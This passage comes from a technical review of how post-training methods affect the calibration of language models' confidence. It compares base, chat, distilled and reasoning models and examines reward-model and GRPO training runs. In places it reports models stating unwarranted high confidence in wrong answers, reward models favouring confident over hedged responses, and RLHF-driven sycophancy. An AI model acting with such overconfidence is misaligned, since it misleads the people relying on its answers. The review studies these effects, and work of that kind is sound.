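|---|---|
| Base, word or phrase | Good on all four datasets |
| Base, sentence | Good on all four datasets |
| Base, step-by-step reasoning | Underconfident on mathematics |
| Chat, word, phrase or sentence | Often poor, usually overconfident |
| Chat, step-by-step reasoning | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

The same base models were well calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately and poorly calibrated when they reasoned first, so the subject did not cause the poor calibration. They were underconfident partly because confidence was defined as the share of sampled solutions that give the most common answer. If 30 of 50 solutions to a problem end in 42 and the other 20 end in various wrong numbers, the confidence is 0.6. But on GSM8K, an answer with such a clear lead is almost always right, so accuracy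 is close to 1. A user who sees only one of the 50 solutions has just a 60% chance of seeing a correct one.

Nakkiran and colleagues also ran their add-on test, which checks whether a model can predict its own answers, on five Qwen2.5 base models. They used GSM8K questions and all three answer styles. Calibration was poor where the add-on predicted poorly, which happened with step-by-step reasoning and when the smallest model answered in sentences. This fits their theory, but with 15 data points from one model family and one dataset, some other property of long reasoning could be responsible.

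Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, they found that calibration did not improve with ability. Base models that answered directly were about equally well calibrated whether they were accurate or not. The two studies measured different signals. A small model may have trouble with the lettered multiple-choice format, which would affect its token confidence there but not its semantic confidence in free answers.

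One comparison in the study separates types of post-training by testing the base model Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, and a version with the same fine-tuning followed by DPO. The base and fine-tuned models were both better calibrated than the DPO model, which was significantly miscalibrated. This result matches the study's theory, but it comes from only one model lineage, and the DPO stage also used different data.

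Models that process images offer some further evidence that supervised fine-tuning doesn't always harm calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL on questions about pictures before and after their final fine-tuning stage. Accuracy and average confidence both rose, and calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened. The LLaVA comparison doesn't start from a true base model, because LLaVA's developers built it on a chat model.

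### Several kinds of training in one release

Most chat models have been through more than one kind of post-training, and a comparison with the base model measures the combined effect. Meta combined supervised fine-tuning with DPO for Llama 3.1. Alibaba originally made the 4- and 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat models by distilling larger Qwen3 models. Google used both distillation from a larger chat model and reinforcement learning for Gemma 3. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call all of these models "instruction-tuned". ECE increased least in the two Llama models when they were given the same plain prompt as the base versions, except that the increase in Qwen3 30B was close to that in the smaller Llama. But the three families also differ in their data, size and pretraining, so this does not show that DPO harms calibration less than distillation does.

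The term "base" can be just as imprecise. Google also used distillation to pretrain the Gemma 3 base models, which learned from a teacher's token probabilities. In the 2026 study, one had an ECE of 0.062, close to those of the other base models, and the other had a somewhat higher ECE of 0.103. Learning from a teacher therefore doesn't have to produce the extreme token confidence found in the Gemma chat models. The supervised stage in the Mistral lineage was also a form of distillation, because ChatGPT had written the example conversations.

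Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense name several possible causes of the damage, including the conversational format, sycophancy from RLHF, and benchmarks that reward guessing by giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. All are plausible, but researchers have isolated only the effect of the format, by changing it while keeping the model fixed. To measure the others, they need checkpoints from before and after each training stage, or training runs that change one ingredient at a time.

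## Reasoning models and frontier systems compared as released

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, often with false starts and second attempts. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, distillation from another reasoning model, or both. In the idealized theory of reward training, training does not change the confidence a model states after the same reasoning and answer. But reasoning models write very different text from chat models before they state their confidence, so the confidence they state can still change a great deal.

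### A distilled reasoning model and its chat sibling

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with chat models from the same four families. The test used 1,000 questions from each of six sets: TriviaQA, NonambigQA (search queries with only one reading), and the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. The prompt told each model to solve the problem, assess its confidence step by step, and then pick one of ten confidence ranges, from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). Three of the reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence as instructed, so the researchers inserted a sentence that made them begin doing so.

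The most useful comparison here is between R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which share the base model Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek made the distilled model by fine-tuning the base on text written by its larger reasoning model, R1, without further reinforcement learning. Alibaba post-trained the same base to make the chat model. On TriviaQA the two were about equally accurate (0.727 for the distilled model and 0.718 for the chat model), but the distilled model had an ECE of 0.042 and the chat model 0.129. On NonambigQA the distilled model was slightly less accurate and still had the lower ECE, so better answers can't explain its lower ECE. The chat model chose one of the two highest confidence ranges for more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers. The distilled model used more of the scale, although it rarely went below 55%.

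The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. When Yoon and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA test on five resampled sets of questions, average ECE was 0.051 for the distilled model and 0.100 for the chat model, a gap of 0.049, compared with 0.087 in the original test. The test also compares two finished products, so the difference could come from anything in either company's training recipe.

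Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model was better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set. Their full results contain a fourth exception: R1-Distill had a slightly higher ECE than the chat model on mathematical MMLU-Pro questions (0.105 against 0.094). In their main tables, two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, also have identical scores on all six question sets, which is almost certainly a copying error. The repeated row probably belongs to QwQ, because it lists an accuracy of 0.768 on TriviaQA, while Qwen3's accuracy there was 0.742 in two other tests. With the fourth exception counted and Qwen3 left out, the reasoning model was still better on every measure in 26 of 30 combinations.

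In the three exceptions that Yoon and colleagues acknowledge, the chat model had the higher AUROC. They attribute this to the multiple-choice format, because the model could use the options to identify which of its answers were doubtful. A chat model tended to state 95% confidence when the answer it had worked out was among the options. When it wasn't, the model picked the closest option and stated 85%.

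### The answer format changes the result

The ten labeled ranges matter. Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the labels, and again letting the model choose any probability.

| Question set and format | ECE, chat | ECE, distilled | AUROC, chat | AUROC, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, ten labeled ranges | 0.129 | 0.042 | 0.769 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA, labels only | 0.099 | 0.059 | 0.756 | 0.762 |
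| TriviaQA, free number | 0.195 | 0.184 | 0.735 | 0.806 |
| NonambigQA, ten labeled ranges | 0.297 | 0.195 | 0.720 | 0.749 |
| NonambigQA, labels only | 0.259 | 0.219 | 0.705 | 0.736 |
| NonambigQA, free number | 0.374 | 0.380 | 0.672 | 0.770 |

When the models could write any number, the distilled model's advantage in ECE almost disappeared on TriviaQA and reversed slightly on NonambigQA, but its advantage in AUROC grew. The other three families behaved similarly. In this format, the reasoning model had the higher AUROC in all eight comparisons but the lower ECE in only five. Reasoning therefore seems to help a model distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones in any format, while the level of its confidence depends heavily on the scale given in the prompt.

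### What happens during the reasoning

Yoon and colleagues repeatedly interrupted R1-Distill's chain of thought as it worked out which Athenian reformer had set up the council of 500, each time asking for an answer and a confidence. The model always answered Cleisthenes, but its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting detail, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again once it had rejected him.

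To test whether such movements improve calibration in general, the researchers interrupted the models at eleven points, from before the reasoning began to its end. They used the two factual question sets because accuracy on them hardly changes during reasoning. In most cases, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as they reasoned. The chat models also reasoned step by step, but their calibration did not improve consistently, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before any reasoning.

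They then edited R1-Distill's reasoning and asked it for a new answer and confidence. GPT-4.1 made two of the edits. One removed hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". The other removed the alternatives the model had considered and its changes of direction, leaving only the text that supported the final answer.

| Reasoning before the stated confidence, TriviaQA | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
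| Complete | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| Without the explicit assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 |

Thinking about its own confidence helped the model only slightly. Considering other answers helped much more, while a one-sided argument left ECE no better than no reasoning. Removing the hedges made the model overconfident, and it almost always stated either 95% or 65%. But its ranking of answers by confidence improved, because the answers it gave 65% were usually wrong.

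The two edits by GPT-4.1 overlap. In an example that Yoon and colleagues print, the version without alternatives has also lost all its hedges, so the fairest comparison is with the version without hedges. Compared with that version, removing the alternatives raised ECE by a further 0.052 and lowered AUROC by 0.103. A model could also be expected to become surer after reading an argument with the objections deleted. The experiment shows that stated confidence depends on the text before it, but it doesn't show that reasoning models judge themselves well.

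A test with chat models supports the same explanation. Yoon and colleagues prompted them with three examples of R1-Distill's reasoning, and they imitated its style. On TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 for GLM-4, matching its reasoning counterpart GLM-Z1, from 0.135 to 0.091 for Qwen2.5-Instruct, and from 0.118 to 0.096 for EXAONE-3.5. AUROC rose for all three, and the results on NonambigQA showed the same pattern. Qwen3 allows another check because the same weights can answer with or without thinking. In the test that used only verbal labels, which the duplicated row does not affect, thinking lowered its TriviaQA ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778.

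A chat model can therefore get much of the benefit without any new training. At least in these families, reasoning training mainly teaches a model to write this kind of text unprompted. But writing it doesn't help every signal. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning before the answer can break semantic calibration even in base models.

### From no reasoning to a great deal

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, studied the same R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and varied how long it reasoned. They drew 270 questions from TriviaQA, SimpleQA, MMLU, GSM8K and AIME 2024, and removed the options from the multiple-choice ones. They shortened the reasoning by cutting it off, and lengthened it by appending "Wait," and letting the model continue. The model then gave an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%.

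Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56). With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Confidence in right answers stayed near 95%, while confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%, which is still far too high for wrong answers but low enough to distinguish them from right ones. The factual questions are the most informative because reasoning barely changed accuracy on them (51% without it and 53% with about 220 tokens), yet AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84.

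Podolak and Verma compared this with semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers differ in meaning. With ten short answers per question, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.89 on the factual questions, using roughly as many tokens as the method that scored 0.84. Its lead was wider on mathematics, at 0.86 against 0.73. However, the two methods were evaluated on different answers. Semantic entropy was evaluated on the most common of ten answers written without reasoning, and on mathematics only 25% of these were correct, compared with 56% of the answers that followed reasoning.

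They suggest that the model has no internal estimate of its own uncertainty to report, and that it has to explore possible answers in writing and then summarize what it finds. To test this, they gave R1-Distill's reasoning to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, and derived a confidence score from that model's predictions of the final answer. After about 3,400 tokens, this score had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for R1-Distill's own confidence. The written reasoning is evidently enough to produce a good score, but the network may still contain a signal that R1-Distill can't express as a number without reasoning first. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.57, so GPT-4o-mini wasn't simply recovering the number that R1-Distill would state.

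### Why other studies find overconfidence

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They found that reasoning models are typically overconfident and that deeper reasoning makes them more so. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five question sets. All four models were usually right on MMLU and on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge, and were fairly well calibrated on both. They were poorly calibrated on StrategyQA, which requires several implicit steps, on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, and on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts. Their stated confidence on these three was typically above 85%.

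Mei and colleagues had no chat models for comparison, so their results can't show whether training a model to reason improved or harmed its stated confidence. The only outside figure they cite, the ECE of GPT-4 before RLHF, measures token confidence. Both studies can be right about the same model, because a reasoning model can be poorly calibrated and still be better calibrated than its chat counterpart. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, for example, R1-Distill got 40% of the questions right and had an ECE of 0.245, which is clearly poor, but its chat counterpart got 33% right and had an ECE of 0.431.

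Question difficulty explains much of the remaining disagreement. Across the five question sets, ECE had an almost perfect negative correlation with accuracy for three of the models Mei and colleagues tested. For Gemini the correlation was −1. A model that stated 90% confidence on every question would produce the same pattern. Claude's correlation was weaker, at −0.69, so its confidence followed difficulty somewhat better. Each correlation is based on only five data points.

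The amount of reasoning also differs between the studies. Podolak and Verma's largest gain came from moving from none to a few hundred tokens, whereas Mei and colleagues compared low, medium and high settings in models that were already reasoning. Averaged over Claude and o3-mini, the higher settings gave better calibration, despite the paper's general conclusion. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% from the lowest setting to the highest, and ECE fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy hardly rose and ECE increased. More reasoning can help a model solve a physics problem, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, and reasoning for longer may only produce more support for a guess. Yoon and colleagues likewise found that forcing models to reason past the point where they would naturally stop did not reliably improve calibration.

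Mei and colleagues found further evidence of growing overconfidence in questions that a model got wrong at every setting. Between the lowest and highest settings, ECE on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. ECE on a set of wrong answers equals the average confidence, so both models grew more confident in their wrong answers. This doesn't show that their confidence became less informative, because discrimination would have improved if confidence in right answers rose by more.

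*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) also found that larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident. However, the models were judging how confident experts are in statements about climate and health, not how confident to be in their own answers. Reasoning models got 48.7% of these judgments right and a system that could search for evidence got 89.3%, so, as with SimpleQA, the models lacked information more than reasoning.

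*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports that models tend to state higher confidence after shorter or less elaborate reasoning. Mei and colleagues made a different comparison, which may explain why the two findings seem to conflict. They changed the reasoning setting for the same questions, whereas a model that chooses its own length will probably write less on easy questions, where high confidence is justified. *Thinking Out Loud* also found that reasoning models answered "I don't know" much less often on factual tests, a drawback it describes as appearing in small models. A model's stated confidence can therefore rank its answers better even though the model declines to answer less often.

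The prompt also accounts for some of the difference. Mei and colleagues found that calibration changed little across four prompts, including one that asked for five candidate answers. But they asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, the kind of format in which R1-Distill lost most of its ECE advantage in the other study. Podolak and Verma used the same scale but measured ranking, which held up in that format.

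An instruction that improves calibration in one company's model can worsen it in another's, as a further experiment by Mei and colleagues shows. They gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked the copy how likely the answer was to be right. A neutral request slightly worsened average ECE. When they asked the copy to look for flaws, calibration improved for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, most of all on SimpleQA. But Claude became more overconfident on average, and the share of its answers with a confidence between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

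### Frontier systems on chemistry questions

Commercial systems have changed since these studies. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the paper on self-distillation, also tested 12 leading models on chemistry questions without training them. Seven of the results show the range.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.027 | 0.090 |
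| GPT-5.4 | 0.729 | 0.802 | 0.080 | 0.154 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.724 | 0.874 | 0.155 | 0.201 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.719 | 0.997 | 0.278 | 0.276 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.714 | 0.929 | 0.214 | 0.237 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.633 | 0.608 | 0.106 | 0.173 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.567 | 1.000 | 0.433 | 0.433 |

Capability alone doesn't determine calibration in Zhang and colleagues' data. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 all answered between 71% and 73% of the questions correctly, yet their ECE ranged from 0.080 to 0.278. Zhang and colleagues call the overall pattern a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration", meaning that more capable models remain overconfident. Their results fit that name poorly, because the most accurate model was also the best calibrated and GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident.

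Differences in post-training are a plausible explanation for that spread. Zhang and colleagues attribute the near-certainty of the Gemini models and several open models to RLHF and distillation. An outside comparison can't test this, because the companies disclose too little about their training and the models also differ in pretraining and size.

The Brier scores indicate how well each model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A model that always states 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its error rate, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to this, with a Brier score of 0.276 and an error rate of 0.281. A model with Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy that always stated 83.8% would have a perfect ECE and a Brier score of 0.136. Opus scored lower, at 0.090, so its confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

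The test appears to have had only 210 questions, since all 12 accuracies are multiples of 1/210. That may be too few to distinguish Opus's calibration from perfect calibration. The large differences between models are well beyond what chance would explain, but they come from one subject and one way of asking.

### Frontier systems on questions chosen to defeat them

Claude Opus 4.6 looks much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, whose 2,500 questions come from nearly 1,000 experts. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) explains how the company scores calibration on the test. Each model gives a final answer and a confidence, another model checks the answer, and Scale AI computes a root-mean-square calibration error:

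$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\left(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\right)^2}$$

Squaring gives large errors more weight, so this measure is never smaller than ECE computed with the same bins. An encyclopedia article on *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's figures from February 18, 2026. The last column, added here, shows the error a model with the same accuracy would have if it always stated 100% confidence.

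| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error if always certain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4 | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 94 |

The first three models have similar calibration errors but differ in the last column. Gemini 3.1 Pro was only 4 points better than a model that is always certain, and its error is comparatively low mainly because it answered more questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro were about 20 points better than constant certainty, so they lowered their confidence on at least some of these questions, but not nearly enough. Gemini was also close to constant certainty on the chemistry questions, which makes it less likely that either test's prompt caused its high confidence.

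Higher accuracy hasn't guaranteed lower calibration error over time, either. On Scale AI's board in August 2025, the lowest calibration error was 34, for a model that got 20.3% of the questions right. Every model in the February table had a higher calibration error, including Gemini, which was more than twice as accurate.

These errors overstate how miscalibrated the models would be in ordinary use, because of how the organizers chose the questions. They accepted a question only if several leading models had failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 80% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. It would show 80% confidence and 0% accuracy on a test made up of only those 20. The effect is strongest for the models used to filter the questions, but newer models are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

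Wrong reference answers add to the error, because a correct answer given with full confidence is then scored as a confident mistake. The same encyclopedia article cites an investigation by FutureHouse, a research organization, which suggested in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's team partly replicated the finding.

Newer systems have since scored higher on accuracy. On the Diamond version of the exam, Scale Labs listed a top score of 60.6% in late 2026, with Gemini 4 Argon at 53.2%. The calibration scores above are for earlier models, so the differences between companies in early 2026 are a poor guide to how their newer systems behave.

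### Which systems reveal their token probabilities

All of these frontier scores measure stated confidence. Researchers can compare the calibration of a system's statements with that of its token probabilities only if the company returns those probabilities. Mei and colleagues wrote in 2025 that leading closed reasoning models generally gave no access to logits, so they measured only stated confidence.

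Access to token probabilities varied by company and model. In 2025, Anthropic's API returned none. OpenAI's API returned only those of the most probable tokens at each position for chat models such as GPT-4o, and none for its o-series reasoning models. Google offered token probabilities for some Gemini models through its cloud platform. DeepSeek's API did not return them for R1, but anyone with enough hardware could run the published weights and read every probability. More recently, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reported P(True) for GPT-5.2, which suggests that OpenAI's API gave them at least some token probabilities for that model.

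Both signals are available for models with published weights, such as R1-Distill and Qwen3, though the probability of the final answer is of little use after long reasoning. For closed models, semantic confidence is the practical alternative, but each sampled answer may take thousands of tokens if the model reasons first. Semantic confidence also can't replace token confidence in a study of training, because training can change the two by different amounts.

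## Training runs with reinforcement learning

Comparisons of released models can't separate the effects of different kinds of training. In a training run, researchers choose the starting weights, the data and the objective, and they can test the model before training and at checkpoints. If two runs differ only in their objective, the objective is the likely cause of any difference in the results. The language models in the runs below have at most 14 billion parameters, and their training was short by commercial standards, so the runs are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size in a large system.

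### How rising accuracy hides overconfidence

Reinforcement learning usually makes a model more accurate, and this alone can lower its ECE. If confidence is above accuracy in every bin, the ECE formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

Suppose training raises mean confidence from 0.80 to 0.90 and accuracy from 0.40 to 0.60. ECE falls from 0.40 to 0.30, although the model has become more confident. The model makes fewer mistakes, but it may state more confidence in each one or assign it a higher probability.

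Ma and colleagues, whose *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* contains the mode-collapse proposition, recognized this problem. They added positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. However, accuracy still affects PCE. In the example, every bin is overconfident, so PCE equals ECE and falls by the same amount. Average confidence in wrong answers and AUROC would both be more informative.

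Many papers report accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) but not mean confidence. ECE is never smaller than mean confidence minus accuracy, so accuracy plus ECE gives an upper limit on mean confidence. If no bin is underconfident, the sum equals mean confidence. In the example, the sum rises from 0.80 to 0.90.

### Reward models prefer confident responses

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the reward models used in RLHF favor high stated confidence. They used RewardBench, a dataset that pairs a preferred response to each prompt with a rejected one. They added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, then appended a random high score (7 to 10) or low score (0 to 3) to each response.

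When two copies of a response differed only in their stated confidence score, the reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher score, whether the response was preferred or rejected. When the rejected response had the high score and the preferred response had the low one, the models chose the rejected response much more often than they did on the original data. All the reward models tested had this bias to some degree, though it was weaker without the added instruction.

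However, a rejected response isn't necessarily false, and the usual training data for reward models rarely contain confidence scores. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by using questions with known answers and hedging the responses in ordinary words. They tested five reward models, including the top model in a public ranking. All five scored a plain wrong answer higher than the same answer after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in scoring it above a wrong one dropped by 22.6% on average.

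Some reward models' preference for confidence was weakly related to whether they could identify the correct answer. Fein and colleagues also added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which version earned the highest reward. The correlation between the preferred level and whether the reward model had ranked the correct answer first was 0.35 for one model, 0.27 and 0.18 for two others, and below 0.1 for the remaining two.

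Reward models may favor plain statements over emphatic ones. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), earlier research found that reward models gave hedged statements negative rewards and scored statements with words of certainty below plain ones.

### From the reward model to the trained model

Unlike Fein and colleagues, Leng and colleagues trained language models with these rewards. They started from versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning, and trained them with proximal policy optimization (PPO) on 20,480 prompts. In one run, the prompts did not ask for the model's confidence. In another, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, so the reward model scored responses that included a confidence number. The table averages the results for stated confidence over six question sets.

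| Llama 3 8B, answering directly | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.515 | 0.426 | 0.551 | 0.941 |
| PPO, no prompts ask for confidence | 0.541 | 0.411 | 0.545 | 0.952 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.538 | 0.459 | 0.506 | 0.997 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but Llama's ECE fell in nine of their 12 tests, which covered answers with and without step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose in all nine. Mistral 7B's ECE rose on five of the six question sets when the model answered directly, but by less than 0.02 each time.

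Training did clear harm when the reward model could see the stated confidence. On grade-school math and object counting, Llama's accuracy and ECE added up to 1 and its AUROC was exactly 0.5, which are the values that stating 10 out of 10 for every answer would produce. The effect was weaker in Mistral, where accuracy plus ECE rose from 0.947 to 0.965. Mistral's training used a lower learning rate and a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model.

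This fits the theory that reward training changes the confidence a model states after a given answer only if the reward also scores the stated number.

### A GRPO run on mathematics

Ma and colleagues used RLVR to train Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, on math problems for about 120 steps. They used GRPO with eight responses per question and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They report that on AIME 2024, mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, and PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

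The paper doesn't specify whether this confidence was stated or read from tokens. Token confidence is more likely, because the two PCE values match the token-confidence averages in the paper's main results, and the training prompts did not ask for a stated confidence. But those averages cover five sets of math problems, and for AIME 2024 alone the main results list token PCE values of 0.431 and 0.505. A mean confidence of 0.98 on AIME 2024 doesn't fit either signal, because mean confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, which after training was 0.795 for token confidence and 0.915 for stated confidence. The rise from 0.88 to 0.98 is therefore hard to interpret as a measurement of either signal.

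The main results are more useful because they include both stated confidence and token probabilities before and after training. The averages below are calculated from the scores for the five sets. Ma and colleagues report different averages for token AUROC before training (0.796) and token ECE after training (0.248).

| Signal | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence, before | 0.490 | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.776 |
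| Token confidence, after | 0.604 | 0.263 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before | 0.464 | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after | 0.574 | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points, while expected calibration error (ECE) fell for both token confidence and stated confidence. The sum of accuracy and ECE rose from 0.801 to 0.867 for token confidence and from 0.899 to 0.946 for stated confidence, so both kinds of confidence probably increased, but by less than accuracy did.

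Ma and colleagues' main evidence that training made the model more overconfident is the rise in token PCE, but this evidence is questionable. PCE sums only some of ECE's terms, so it can't be larger than ECE when both use the same bins. Yet after training, token PCE is 0.362 and token ECE is 0.263. For stated confidence, PCE fell along with ECE.

The loss of discrimination is better supported. The AUROC of stated confidence fell on all five sets and ended close to chance. The AUROC of token confidence fell on four of the five, but token confidence remained much better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Some of these sets are small exams, so the individual changes are uncertain.

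The two signals also come from different responses, so the table can't show how closely they agreed on a given answer. The model was about three percentage points less accurate when it was prompted to state its confidence. Ma and colleagues measured both signals only at the start and end of the run. No one appears to have tracked both on the same answers throughout a training run.

Confidence may not always rise. Ma and colleagues repeated the training with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, and ECE fell in nine of ten comparisons, though they did not specify the confidence signal. Average accuracy plus ECE rose from 0.831 to 0.860 for Qwen but fell from 0.711 to 0.691 for Llama.

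*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that nothing in the RLVR objective specifically corrects confident errors. When all eight responses to a question give the same wrong answer, semantic confidence is 1, but GRPO makes no update.

### The probability of the final decision

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning in the Amazon study *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026). They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and separately on 500 from OpenAI Moderation, where the model labels prompts safe or unsafe. They used OpenBookQA and XSTest to test the models on unfamiliar data. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that gave the final decision, such as "B" or "Unsafe". The table shows averages over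 the three models.

| Accuracy / ECE | Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.750 / 0.226 | 0.763 / 0.074 | 0.798 / 0.187 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.863 / 0.123 | 0.869 / 0.046 | 0.911 / 0.077 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.794 / 0.193 | 0.865 / 0.042 | 0.885 / 0.113 |
| XSTest | 0.798 / 0.189 | 0.830 / 0.090 | 0.846 / 0.153 |

GRPO lowered ECE on every test, but Yaldiz and colleagues attribute this largely to better accuracy. Their CommonsenseQA results support this explanation. Accuracy plus ECE, which approximates average confidence when a model is overconfident, was between 0.973 and 0.979 for the three starting models and between 0.981 and 0.988 after GRPO. The models were already nearly certain of every decision before training, and GRPO preserved that extreme confidence.

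Yaldiz and colleagues ran two further experiments that show where this certainty came from. They first drew 64 responses per question from each starting model. The decision token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to almost 100% of responses, depending on the model and dataset, whether the decision was right or wrong. They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to a different decision. The model switched to that decision in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The decision token therefore mostly copies the reasoning's conclusion, as the results of Ma, Schell and colleagues on arithmetic problems also suggested.

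Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that RLVR can't improve calibration because the model never produces less confident decisions that training could reinforce. Even if it did, a reward for correctness alone would not favor them. Wang and colleagues describe a similar obstacle for stated confidence. The update to each confidence value is proportional to how often the model samples it, so training has little effect on values the model rarely states.

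The advantage of supervised fine-tuning is harder to interpret. Yaldiz and colleagues trained the supervised models to give a decision immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first. The supervised models' final token therefore had to reflect their uncertainty about the question, while the GRPO models' final token could copy a conclusion they had already written. To separate the effect of the objective from that of reasoning, they would also need to test GRPO without reasoning or supervised fine-tuning on responses that include reasoning.

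### The same reward with different algorithms

The choice of algorithm can matter even when the reward encourages honest probabilities. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disrupting a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. The model stated a probability, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the observed result, which is a proper scoring rule like the Brier score.

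| Algorithm | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each response's reward with the average of the others but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO pushed predictions to the highest or lowest value available, while predictions from the other three methods stayed close to the true probabilities.

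A small example shows why. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and half the responses in a group predict 0.8 and the other half 0.9. If the event happens, 0.9 earns about 0.12 more than 0.8. If it doesn't, 0.9 earns about 0.69 less. The average difference is

$$0.8 \times 0.12 - 0.2 \times 0.69 \approx -0.04$$

so 0.8 is the better prediction. GRPO divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation, which makes the difference 2 in either case. The average becomes

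$$0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 2 = +1.2$$

and training now favors 0.9. The division removes the extra penalty for a confident mistake, which is what makes the scoring rule reward honesty.

When researchers add stated confidence to the reward to improve calibration, this bias can cause GRPO to produce overconfidence even with a proper scoring rule. It can't explain the changes in Ma and colleagues' GRPO run, because the reward there did not depend on stated confidence.

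## Training runs with distillation

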